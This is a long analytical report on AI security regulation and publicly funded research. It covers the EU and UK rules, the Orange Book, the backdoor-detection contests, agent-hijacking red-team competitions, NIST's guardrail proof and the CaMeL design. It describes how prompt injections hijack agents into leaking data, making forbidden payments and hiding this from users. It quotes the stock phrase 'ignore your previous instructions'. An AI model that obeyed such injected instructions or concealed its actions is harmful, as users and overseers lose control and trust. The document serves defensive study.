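For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own system, prepares technical documentation and signs a declaration that the system complies. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a checklist from a German research institute, suggests keeping records of error rates and reports of robustness tests. National authorities can later demand the evidence and order an unsafe system off the market. AI in a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through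 that product's approval process. The maximum penalty is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to myctrl.tools' *Art. 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*. For large companies the higher figure applies, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million.

These rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Legislators postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

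A separate provision of the Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models and the machines that hold them, which includes guarding the weights against theft.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies more broadly, to nearly all hardware and software that connects to a device or network, whether or not it contains AI. Manufacturers must design these products securely, ship them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix new flaws for a support period, usually at least five years. The Act would cover an invoice assistant sold as an installed program, along with the maker's cloud service that the program depends on, but generally not an assistant that exists only as a website.

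Makers of most products can assess themselves under this act too, while riskier categories, such as firewalls, need more outside checking. The maximum fine for breaking the main requirements is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover. As adopted, the act makes those requirements binding from 11 December 2027. The reporting duty came earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours.

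### From a voluntary code to a standard

Britain began with a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which its government published in January 2025. The code's 13 principles run from design to the disposal of old models and data. It builds on the joint international guidelines of 2023 but is more precise about who must do what. Under the code, for example, developers must test a model's security before releasing it, and the organisation that runs the system must monitor it. This makes it harder for each side to blame the other after an attack.

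The government took the code to ETSI, a European standards organisation whose members include companies, public bodies and universities. ETSI published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025 and a full European Standard, EN 304 223, by early 2026. The standard separates what an organisation "shall" do from what it "should" do, so an assessor can check each "shall" item individually.

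The ETSI standard is voluntary, and ETSI cannot fine anyone for ignoring it. If a customer writes the standard into a contract, the customer decides who checks compliance and what happens after a failure. Following the standard also does not give a company the AI Act's presumption of compliance, because the Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk systems.

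Britain has made part of a similar voluntary code legally binding. In 2018 the government published the code, which had 13 guidelines for internet-connected consumer products, such as cameras and baby monitors. ETSI turned it into a standard, and Parliament then passed a law that made only three of the guidelines compulsory. The law took effect in April 2024, six years after the code was published. Manufacturers must now avoid universal default passwords, tell people how to report flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The regulator can fine a company up to £10 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue.

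### A condition of defence contracts

A buyer can also make security requirements binding by refusing to buy from anyone who doesn't accept them. Congress did this in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the secretary of defence to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires, then change the department's contract rules so that companies have to follow it. The requirement covers any contractor that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI, and extends to model weights, training data and source code.

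The framework must address data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats, and draw on NIST's guidance as far as feasible. Contractors with the most capable systems would face the strictest requirements, similar to those for the government's national security systems. The secretary must consult industry and universities through a public-private partnership and weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the section sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, only for a progress report due in June 2026. A neighbouring section requires a wider review of how the Pentagon secures AI, with findings due by 31 August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

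A contractor that fails to comply could lose the work. If it accepts the terms and then ignores them, the Justice Department can also pursue it for fraud. The law firm Freshfields describes a steady run of settlements in 2025 with companies that had ignored existing cybersecurity clauses in their contracts.

Congress wanted the Pentagon to build the AI framework onto the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its scheme for checking contractors' security. From 10 November 2026, CMMC was to require many companies to pass an outside audit before they could win contracts. The Pentagon suspended that requirement in July. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* that more than 100,000 companies needed an audit and only about 100 assessors could perform one. At one audit a week, each assessor would need about 20 years to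 complete a share of roughly 1,000 audits.

Cost was the other problem. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimated cost of more than $7 billion for small businesses. According to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), the department received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and more than half supported the pause. This is unsurprising, since many of the responses came from the companies that would have paid for the audits. For now, contractors assess themselves against an existing NIST publication, and the government does some checks itself.

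### The Orange Book

The Pentagon had faced a similar shortage of evaluators 40 years earlier. In the 1970s the US Air Force and DARPA paid researchers to work out how one computer could hold secret files while people without clearance also used it. The researchers proposed a security kernel, a core program that would check every attempt to read or write a file and be small and simple enough to analyse completely. Some senior Air Force officials thought industry would solve any problem worth solving. They never fully funded the main project, which ended in 1976.

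Officials then changed strategy. They planned to publish criteria based on the research, rate commercial products against them and rely on demand from buyers to get vendors to meet them. A new centre at the NSA published the criteria in August 1983, and they became known as the Orange Book because of the colour of the cover. Lipner (2015), who took part in the early research and reviewed the criteria, recounts this history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*.

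The ratings ran from D, for minimal protection, to A1, for a mathematically verified design. A C2 system let people control who could read their files and kept a log of what users did. From B1 upwards, a system also had to enforce security labels. If a file was marked Secret, no ordinary program could copy its contents into a file that an uncleared person could read, even if the owner wanted to share it. The centre expected companies to start at C2 and work their way up.

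Evaluation was slow from the start. An early draft of the criteria gave IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as an example of a C2 product, but in 1984 the evaluators rated it C1. People at the time attributed this to RACF's failure to ensure that new files contained no remnants of deleted ones. The final text had no examples, so evaluators and companies argued over what the words meant. Evaluators also demanded design documents well beyond what the criteria required for the lower ratings, so companies hired people to write documents their own engineers had no use for. In an online discussion in 1988, someone defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". From 1984 to 1991 the centre completed two to four evaluations a year.

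Companies had little reason to put up with this because few customers wanted the highly rated products. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above. Digital Equipment, a major computer maker, cancelled its high-security system that year for lack of a market. Commercial customers did not use the labels, and a Navy laboratory found a label-based system almost unusable for military email.

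The government had meanwhile tried to create demand with a 1987 policy, "C2 by '92", that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. It had limited success. Completed evaluations peaked at 17 in 1994, mostly for C2 and B1. C2-style access controls and logs are common today, although Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway.

By the late 1990s independent researchers were finding flaws in commercial products. The worst result, according to Lipner, was that evaluated products fared no better under attack than the others. The classes had also been designed for standalone computers, Schaefer writes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, and by then most computers were on networks.

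### What later rules changed

The newer texts differ from the Orange Book mainly in why a company would comply and who checks its product before sale.

| Text | Why a company would comply | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | Some government buyers wanted a rating | Government evaluators |
| AI Act, Article 15 | It may not sell a high-risk system in the EU otherwise | Usually the company itself |
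| Cyber Resilience Act | It may not sell the product in the EU otherwise | Usually the company itself; outsiders for riskier products |
| ETSI standard | A customer asks for it | Whoever the contract names |
| Section 1513 | It wants defence contracts | Unsettled; the planned outside audits are suspended |

The two European laws avoid both weak demand and slow evaluation. They apply to everyone who sells a covered product, so demand does not depend on one buyer, and most companies can assess their own products instead of waiting for an evaluator. But the checking is weaker, because a company may judge its own product generously and the authorities may look closely only after something has gone wrong.

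Section 1513 is closer to the Orange Book because it depends on government purchasing. Crowell & Moring expect the Pentagon's buying power to influence AI security in the general market. But Lipner concluded that the government of the 1980s was too small a customer to change how companies built their products, which is a good reason for caution. Section 1513 does have an advantage over the Orange Book because it builds on controls that many companies already use, so a contractor could sell much the same product to everyone. The Orange Book's higher ratings required features that only a few government customers wanted.

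No form of enforcement helps if the requirement is wrong. If the Orange Book's labels had been compulsory for every computer on the market, there would have been plenty of demand for evaluations, but many email systems would have been unusable.

### Would rules freeze immature methods?

Opponents of binding rules argue that AI security is too new a field for them. Suppose a law in 2024 had required every AI assistant to block emails containing phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions". Attackers would have reworded their emails the same day. Companies would still be paying for the filter, and after a breach they could tell a court that they had obeyed the law. The Orange Book had a similar effect on research. Lipner says it diverted significant effort into "blind alleys", including the labels and the mathematical models behind them.

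Article 15 mostly avoids this problem by requiring an "appropriate" level of security and leaving the methods to technical standards, which experts can revise without new legislation. But developers can't easily tell what "appropriate" means until the standards exist. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only provided more time. The delay gave engineers longer to develop methods, as opponents would wish, but it left the systems without a binding security duty under Article 15 in the meantime.

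The objection is strong against any rule that prescribes a particular defence against prompt injection, but much weaker against rules on long-established practices such as limiting accounts, keeping logs and fixing known flaws. Britain made this distinction in its law on connected products, which made three simple guidelines binding and left the other ten voluntary.

Lawmakers can also require companies to disclose information without telling them which defence to use. A rule could make the seller of the invoice assistant hire outsiders to attack it every few months and publish how often the attacks succeed. The outsiders would update their attacks as real attackers changed their methods, and customers could compare the security of the $100 assistant with that of the $90 one. The 24-hour warning in the Cyber Resilience Act likewise applies however the product was built. A bipartisan Senate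 bill from October 2026 would add reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors but leave security guidance voluntary (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

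## Does funded research yield defences that hold?

Joint guidance and binding rules both depend on there being defences to recommend or require. If attackers always find a way around those defences, guidance can only help organisations limit the damage, and public funding needs another justification, such as finding weaknesses before criminals do.

A defence that stops every known attack can still fail against an adaptive attack, which an attacker designs after studying that particular defence. In 2019 DARPA and IARPA each announced a large programme that tested this. DARPA's covered images designed to cause model errors, and IARPA's covered backdoors.

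### Deceptive images

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme dealt with evasion attacks, such as altered images that make a vision system misread a stop sign. Earlier defences had mostly stopped one known attack and failed against the next. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and realistic ways to test them. Intel and Georgia Tech led a team that worked on object detection. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google built the tests. Their materials included APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs, taken in public places, of printed patterns designed to fool object detectors.

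In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues showed that a defence's apparent strength depends heavily on how it is tested. They designed a new attack for each of 13 published defences and got past all of them, even though the inventors had tried to test their defences against adaptive attacks.

Training a model on altered images does help. In 2024, after a decade of work, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reached 74 percent accuracy on small pictures that an attacker had altered slightly, about three points above the previous record. The best models classify the unaltered pictures almost perfectly. An attacker with a printed pattern can also make larger changes than these. GARD has since ended, and its lasting products were mostly testing tools, which other organisations have taken up.

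### Hidden backdoors

IARPA's TrojAI programme looked for backdoors in finished models. It assumed that the user has the model but not its training data, as when a company downloads a free model. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a long series of contests that began with image classifiers in 2020 and reached language models in 2024. NIST and other evaluators trained many models, some clean and some with a backdoor. They released some of these models as examples and kept the rest on a closed server. Four research teams, led by ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, submitted programs that examined each hidden model and estimated the chance that it had a backdoor. Outsiders could also enter.

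The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but in a large model the oddities are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, but it needs much more computing, and a language model accepts far too many inputs to search them all.

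The main score was the chance that a detector would rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. In a 2024 contest on language models, the best entries from four teams all scored 1. Every backdoor in that contest worked more than 95 percent of the time. Evaluators then ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result fell to about 0.5.

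Twelve models is a small sample, and the same experiment on an earlier contest gave a milder result, with a median loss below 0.05. But an attacker can choose to plant an unreliable backdoor, and one that works half the time is enough for someone who can trigger it repeatedly.

TrojAI's later contests were about removing backdoors, because a company that has paid for a large model would rather repair it than throw it away. The evaluators multiplied two fractions to get a score they called fidelity:

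fidelity = (share of the backdoor's success rate removed) × (share of the model's ability kept)

The best entry for language models scored about 0.52, where a perfect repair would score 1. A team could get that score by removing 52 percent of the backdoor's effect without reducing the model's ability, or by removing 65 percent and losing a fifth of that ability. Two of the seven leaderboard entries left the models scoring about 25 percent or less on a four-choice exam, no better than guessing.

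The teams also found that clean models can develop weaknesses that look like backdoors. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut even though nobody planted it, and a buyer whose detector flags it may reject an honest supplier's model.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody has solved the complete removal of trojans, and that large language models make the older detection methods obsolete. TrojAI did little work on models with more than seven billion parameters, and current commercial models are much larger. A clean scan of a downloaded language model is therefore weak evidence that it contains no trojan. Companies can protect themselves better by knowing where a model came from and restricting what it can do.

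### From the laboratory to the field

An attack that works in a paper may fail against a military drone outdoors, because the attacker has to contend with distance, weather and the drone's other software, while a laboratory researcher can often alter a model's input exactly as planned. An enemy can also combine methods that researchers usually study separately, such as a printed pattern, radio jamming and a hacked data feed. According to *SABER*, DARPA's page for its newer Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness programme, nobody has practically demonstrated the attacks in operational settings. The risks to AI on the battlefield therefore remain largely unknown.

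DARPA's SABER programme uses an operational red team, a group that attacks real systems where the military would use them. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (DARPA, 2025) describes a 24-month programme that would test ground and aerial systems repeatedly instead of certifying them once. The programme manager's presentation to potential contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), outlines two nine-month exercises, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with a drone. In each, the system's developers try to complete a mission while the red team tries to stop them by attacking the AI.

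The programme scores the red team with a formula:

R = 1 / (θ<sub>P</sub>P + θ<sub>T</sub>T + θ<sub>C</sub>C)

P is the system's performance under attack as a fraction of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three weights (θ) add up to 1. If a vehicle that normally averages 10 miles an hour averages only 4 under attack, P is 0.4. If T is 0.5, C is 0.6 and the weights are equal, the weighted average is 0.5 and R, its reciprocal, is 2. The goal is for R to be 40 percent higher in the last experiment of each exercise than in the first. In this example R would have to reach 2.8, which means attacks would have to become damaging, fast or cheap enough to bring the weighted average down to about 0.36.

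In February 2026, BAE Systems won a $3.9 million SABER contract and Lockheed Martin won one for $4.7 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Both companies are to develop ways of finding weaknesses. SABER could fully succeed without producing any defences, but the military would then know which systems not to rely on and which defences to pay for next.

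### Hijacked agents

Government tests of AI agents show how quickly a good result can collapse under adaptive attack. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports experiments from January 2025 on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The staff used AgentDojo, a public test developed at ETH Zurich that gives an agent an ordinary office task, such as handling email, and hides an attacker's instructions in the material the agent has to read.

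The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11 percent of cases. CAISI's staff and red teamers from Britain's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model. They designed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, so that the attacks could not succeed merely by fitting the examples. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and workplace chat settings, which they were not designed for.

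The model had not changed between the two measurements. A customer who saw only the 11 percent figure would have badly misjudged the risk from a skilled attacker.

Public competitions bring in many more attackers. In 2025, contestants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios, according to *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, a paper by Zou, Lin and colleagues that Britain's AI Security Institute published on its site. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000, or about one in 30, got an agent to break its rules, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. For most of the forbidden actions, contestants could get nearly every agent to comply within 10 to 100 attempts.

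A later competition focused on hostile text in the emails, files and web pages that agents read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results. The researchers came from the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, CAISI and the British institute. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed in most scenarios, an attempt had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and also give the user a final answer that did not reveal it.

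Contestants successfully attacked all 13 models, but some much more often than others. Attacks succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37. General ability explained little of the variation between models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science exam, but attacks on Kimi succeeded only about half as often. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more.

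Training does make models harder to hijack, but contestants broke Meta's SecAlign, which was trained specifically to resist prompt injection, more often than they broke the Claude and GPT models. When the researchers tried the attacks that had beaten Opus on the other models, between 44 and 81 percent worked. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

The rates do not predict how often attacks on a company would succeed. Contestants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a real attacker often has to guess. But each contestant had only one turn with the agent per attempt, and many attempts were rough drafts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses the comparison between models more than the absolute rates. The comparison is more reliable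 because most models faced similar numbers of contestants.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate protects a company less than it seems to, because an attacker can send more than one email. If each email independently has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that 100 emails all fail is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 percent.

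| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% (highest in the 13-model competition) | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% (lowest in the 13-model competition) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the risk of a successful attack over 100 attempts to 1 percent, a developer would need to limit successful attacks to about one in 10,000 attempts. Attacks on the best model in the competition succeeded 50 times as often.

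Real attempts are not independent, however. In another part of its experiment, CAISI gave an agent five harmful tasks and repeated each attack 25 times. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57 percent of the time, and at least one of 25 attempts succeeded 80 percent of the time. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance, at least one success in 25 would be practically certain. The actual rate was lower probably because success rates differed greatly between tasks, and repeating an attack that the agent nearly always resists adds little.

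An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than one who repeats the same attack. A defender can also learn, for instance by blocking a sender after the third suspicious email. The table therefore overstates the danger from a careless attacker who keeps sending one message, and may understate the danger from a patient one who changes both the message and the address. A 98 percent resistance rate is a poor reason to let an assistant send money or files without further checks.

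### What the NIST proof establishes

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt. A guardrail is any rule, filter or other safeguard meant to stop a system from doing something forbidden. The proof, in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

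Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument has four steps:

1. Take some large number n and the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text. So the statement must be true of some forbidden prompts.
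2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that goes through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
3. That search program is short. Only the number n in it varies, and writing down n takes about log<sub>2</sub> n bits, so even a million takes only 20. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
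4. The program would then output a prompt that, according to the verified statement, no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

This version assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. Real models accept a limited amount of text, so Vassilev adds a version for finite prompts. He also points out that the limits are now too large for any organisation to test every prompt that fits.

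Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will get past any guardrails, but this goes beyond the logic above. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without verifying it. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, though it would be useless. It is very plausible that a fixed list of rules will miss some attacks on a useful system, but the competitions are more direct evidence for this than the theorem.

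Even if the conclusion is entirely correct, successful prompts may be rare and hard to find. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding them, and that updating the guardrails can still make attacks harder. A successful prompt may also do little damage, because the theorem does not limit how far developers can restrict the system's tools.

NIST advises developers to keep working on security after release, with red teams that keep looking for new attacks, regular updates to block the attacks they find, and preparations to limit the harm and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev aims to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but a law could require the red-team testing.

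### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Filters and training both depend on recognising an attack. A filter has to pick out the hostile line in an email, or the trained model has to ignore it. Another approach is to assume the model will sometimes be fooled and design the surrounding system to limit the harm. Google DeepMind's CaMeL is the best-known such defence against prompt injection.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. Applied to the invoice assistant, it would go roughly as follows:

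1. An employee asks for reminders to customers who have not paid last month's invoices. A planning model sees this request and a list of tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that searches the mailbox, gets the customer and amount from each invoice, and drafts a reminder.
2. A reading model, which has no tools, goes through the emails and supplies the names and amounts.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may see it, and checks these labels against the company's policies before it uses a tool.

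If a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward all the invoices, the instruction reaches only the reading model, which cannot send anything. The planning model wrote the program before anyone opened the email, and the program has no forwarding step.

The stranger can still supply false data, such as a wrong address for a real customer. The labels guard against this by allowing a policy that could forbid the assistant to send invoices to any address that came from an incoming email. They resemble the Orange Book's unpopular security labels, which may be more useful when an easily deceived program handles the files.

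*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where a central agent hands tasks to several specialised ones. Each of five models faced 949 attacks. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, compared with 0.2 percent when every agent used it. For GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, the success rate fell from 36.1 percent to 0.5 percent.

All the attacks that still succeeded had the same cause. One agent correctly treated some text as untrusted data, but then included it in a request to a second agent, which took the whole request as trusted instructions. The researchers built an extended version that sends instructions and data separately, and no attack succeeded against it.

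None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded against CaMeL, but that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4 percent. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time. The attacks also came from an existing test and were not designed to beat CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general immunity. The better reason to trust CaMeL is that its planning model does not read the emails, so an attacker cannot influence it by wording one cleverly.

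### What the protection costs

CaMeL makes agents less useful. On 112 industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The extended version lowered the share by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. The CaMeL case study in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's, so the loss evidently depends on the tasks. It also seems to be smaller for more capable models, which write better plans.

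Part of the loss is unavoidable. The planning model has to decide what to do without reading the emails, so it cannot carry out an employee's request to "do whatever the accountant's email asks". A company would have to give up that kind of request or make an exception for the accountant, which an intruder in the accountant's mailbox could exploit.

The loss is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. They normally look again after every click, but a CaMeL-style planner has to anticipate every window that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write long programs with many branches, and any given run would leave about half of them unused. The best commercial models kept up to 57 percent of their normal performance. Some small open models improved by up to 19 percent, so careful planning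 can also improve performance.

Foerster and colleagues also demonstrated a deception that the design does not prevent. An attacker who controls part of a web page can mislead the model that looks at the screen into picking the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. The attacker cannot add a new action, but a click on the wrong button may be harmful enough. Policies help less than they do with email, because "click at this point" lacks the clear meaning of "send a message". The researchers tried cross-checks, such as asking another model to confirm what is on the screen, but these, like filters, work only some of the time.

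A loss of 13 points may be acceptable for an office assistant with a few well-defined tools when money or confidential files are at stake, but a loss of 43 percent or more will put off most customers of a general computer-using agent. Guidance could reasonably recommend this kind of design for such office assistants and advise keeping general agents away from anything valuable.

CaMeL's origin is a point in favour of letting companies lead. But university researchers took part in both studies that exposed its gaps, and staff of Norway's defence research establishment co-wrote *CaMeLoT*. Data labelling also goes back to computer security research of the 1970s and 1980s.

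### The precedent of HACMS

DARPA has previously funded defences that held. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme began in 2012 with drones that contained no learned models. At the start, a red team easily took control of a small quadcopter. Researchers then rewrote the most critical software and proved mathematically that it met its specification. They later applied the same methods to Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. DARPA gave the red team six weeks and access to one part of the helicopter's computer, but the team failed to reach the flight controls.

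The programme relied on seL4, a small core program that keeps the other programs on a computer separate from each other. Its original version had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. seL4 was essentially the security kernel that US Air Force researchers had proposed in the 1970s. Public funding produced a defence that withstood attackers who knew how it worked, but this took more than 30 years.

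This method doesn't directly fit a language model, because a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, such as "Program A can never write to program B's memory." "The assistant never obeys a hostile instruction" is too inexact, because an order to forward the invoices is hostile from a stranger and legitimate from the finance director. Even with an exact statement, the prover would have to reason about billions of learned numbers instead of 8,700 lines of code that programmers wrote to be understood. Researchers can prove narrower facts about some models, such as that no tiny change to the pixels of a given picture will alter its label, but such a proof doesn't cover an attacker rewriting an email.

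The HACMS researchers verified only some of the helicopter's software and let unverified software run in a compartment from which it could not affect the flight controls. A developer can isolate a language model in the same way and focus on verifying the ordinary software around it, which controls what the model's output can do. In CaMeL, that software runs the plan and checks the labels. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that the design lacked formal verification.

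Nikolaou and colleagues have begun to fill this gap. Their addition translates the planning model's program into a simplified map of every path it could take, then checks the map against the company's rules before the assistant uses any tool. A rule might require a person to approve any message before it leaves the company. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the planning model tries to repair its program. Because the map is simplified, the check sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also covers only the rules the company has written down, so it can confirm that the plan includes an approval step but not that the approver will read the message.

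## Does the research reach guidance and products?

Much of what public money has produced so far is tests and partial defences. One can find out who uses them by tracing the links from a research contract or testing agreement to a tool, a fix or a published text. Contracts, announcements and code repositories record some of these links. Others are inferred because one step plausibly led to the next, though nobody has documented the connection.

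### From a DARPA programme to Pentagon testers

Two main tools came out of GARD, DARPA's programme on deceptive images. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a free library of programs for attacking and defending models. An engineer can use it to generate altered pictures that fool an image classifier, then add a defence and measure how much it helps. Armory is a testbed that runs such experiments repeatably so that researchers can compare defences.

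DARPA deserves only part of the credit for ART. The toolbox began outside GARD as a way for academics to share code, according to DARPA (2021), and GARD paid to add datasets and evaluation methods. IBM moved it to the Linux Foundation's AI body in July 2020, according to LF AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. The page for a later release, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*, acknowledges a DARPA contract.

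In March 2024 a DARPA official, Matt Turek, said the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). CDAO's slides from February 2024, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems*, list both ART and Armory. CDAO's testing programme, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), now offers HEART, a selection of ART's methods adapted for defence testers. JATIC's *Introduction to HEART* describes guides, examples and a simple interface for people who write little code.

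Any claim that this work has made a military system safer is only an inference. JATIC's page describes what testers can do with HEART but doesn't mention any model they rejected or repaired because of it. The Pentagon would have good reason to keep such results secret.

DARPA also wanted civilian users. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, explained in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6* that the self-driving cars in a future city would be privately owned, so defences had to reach people outside the military. ART has done fairly well by this standard. In June 2026, OpenTrain AI, a site that tracks research code, counted about 6,000 users who had bookmarked ("starred") it on the code-sharing site GitHub. The latest change to its code was in December 2025.

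Armory has attracted much less interest. Its maker, Two Six Technologies, planned to archive the original in 2024 and replaced it with a simpler version, according to *Armory-library*. *Armory-library* also acknowledges funding from DARPA and an Army contract for JATIC. Ecosyste.ms' usage statistics page, *armory-library*, shows 18 stars, 61 downloads in a month and a last code change in about July 2025. The download count may miss copies inside military networks, but the tool evidently has few users elsewhere.

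Both tools address the attacks that researchers worried about when GARD began. ART covers evasion, poisoning, copying a model by querying it, and extracting information about its training data. Armory concentrates on evasion. Neither lists prompt injection as a threat, so they would be little help to someone securing the invoice assistant.

### From a joint test to a repaired product

Joint testing has moved findings into products much faster. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI got early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version.

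CAISI's staff found two new flaws in OpenAI's product, both of a kind found in ordinary software. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections would prevent anyone from exploiting either flaw. Then they combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which got past those protections about half the time. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated its user on websites the user was logged in to. CAISI immediately reported the problem to OpenAI, which fixed it within one business day.

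CAISI had experts in both ordinary software and language models, and they also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search. A team that knew only language models might never have found the two flaws. CAISI's staff initially dismissed them as harmless, and a security team that knew only ordinary software might have stopped there.

This record covers every step from public employees' work to a changed product. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research and evaluations with the improvements. How much CAISI's earlier hijacking experiments contributed is an inference, though a safe one, since the agency had published them only six months before. The evidence for the fix is weaker, because OpenAI reported it itself and neither party published enough detail for outsiders to check whether a modified attack would still work.

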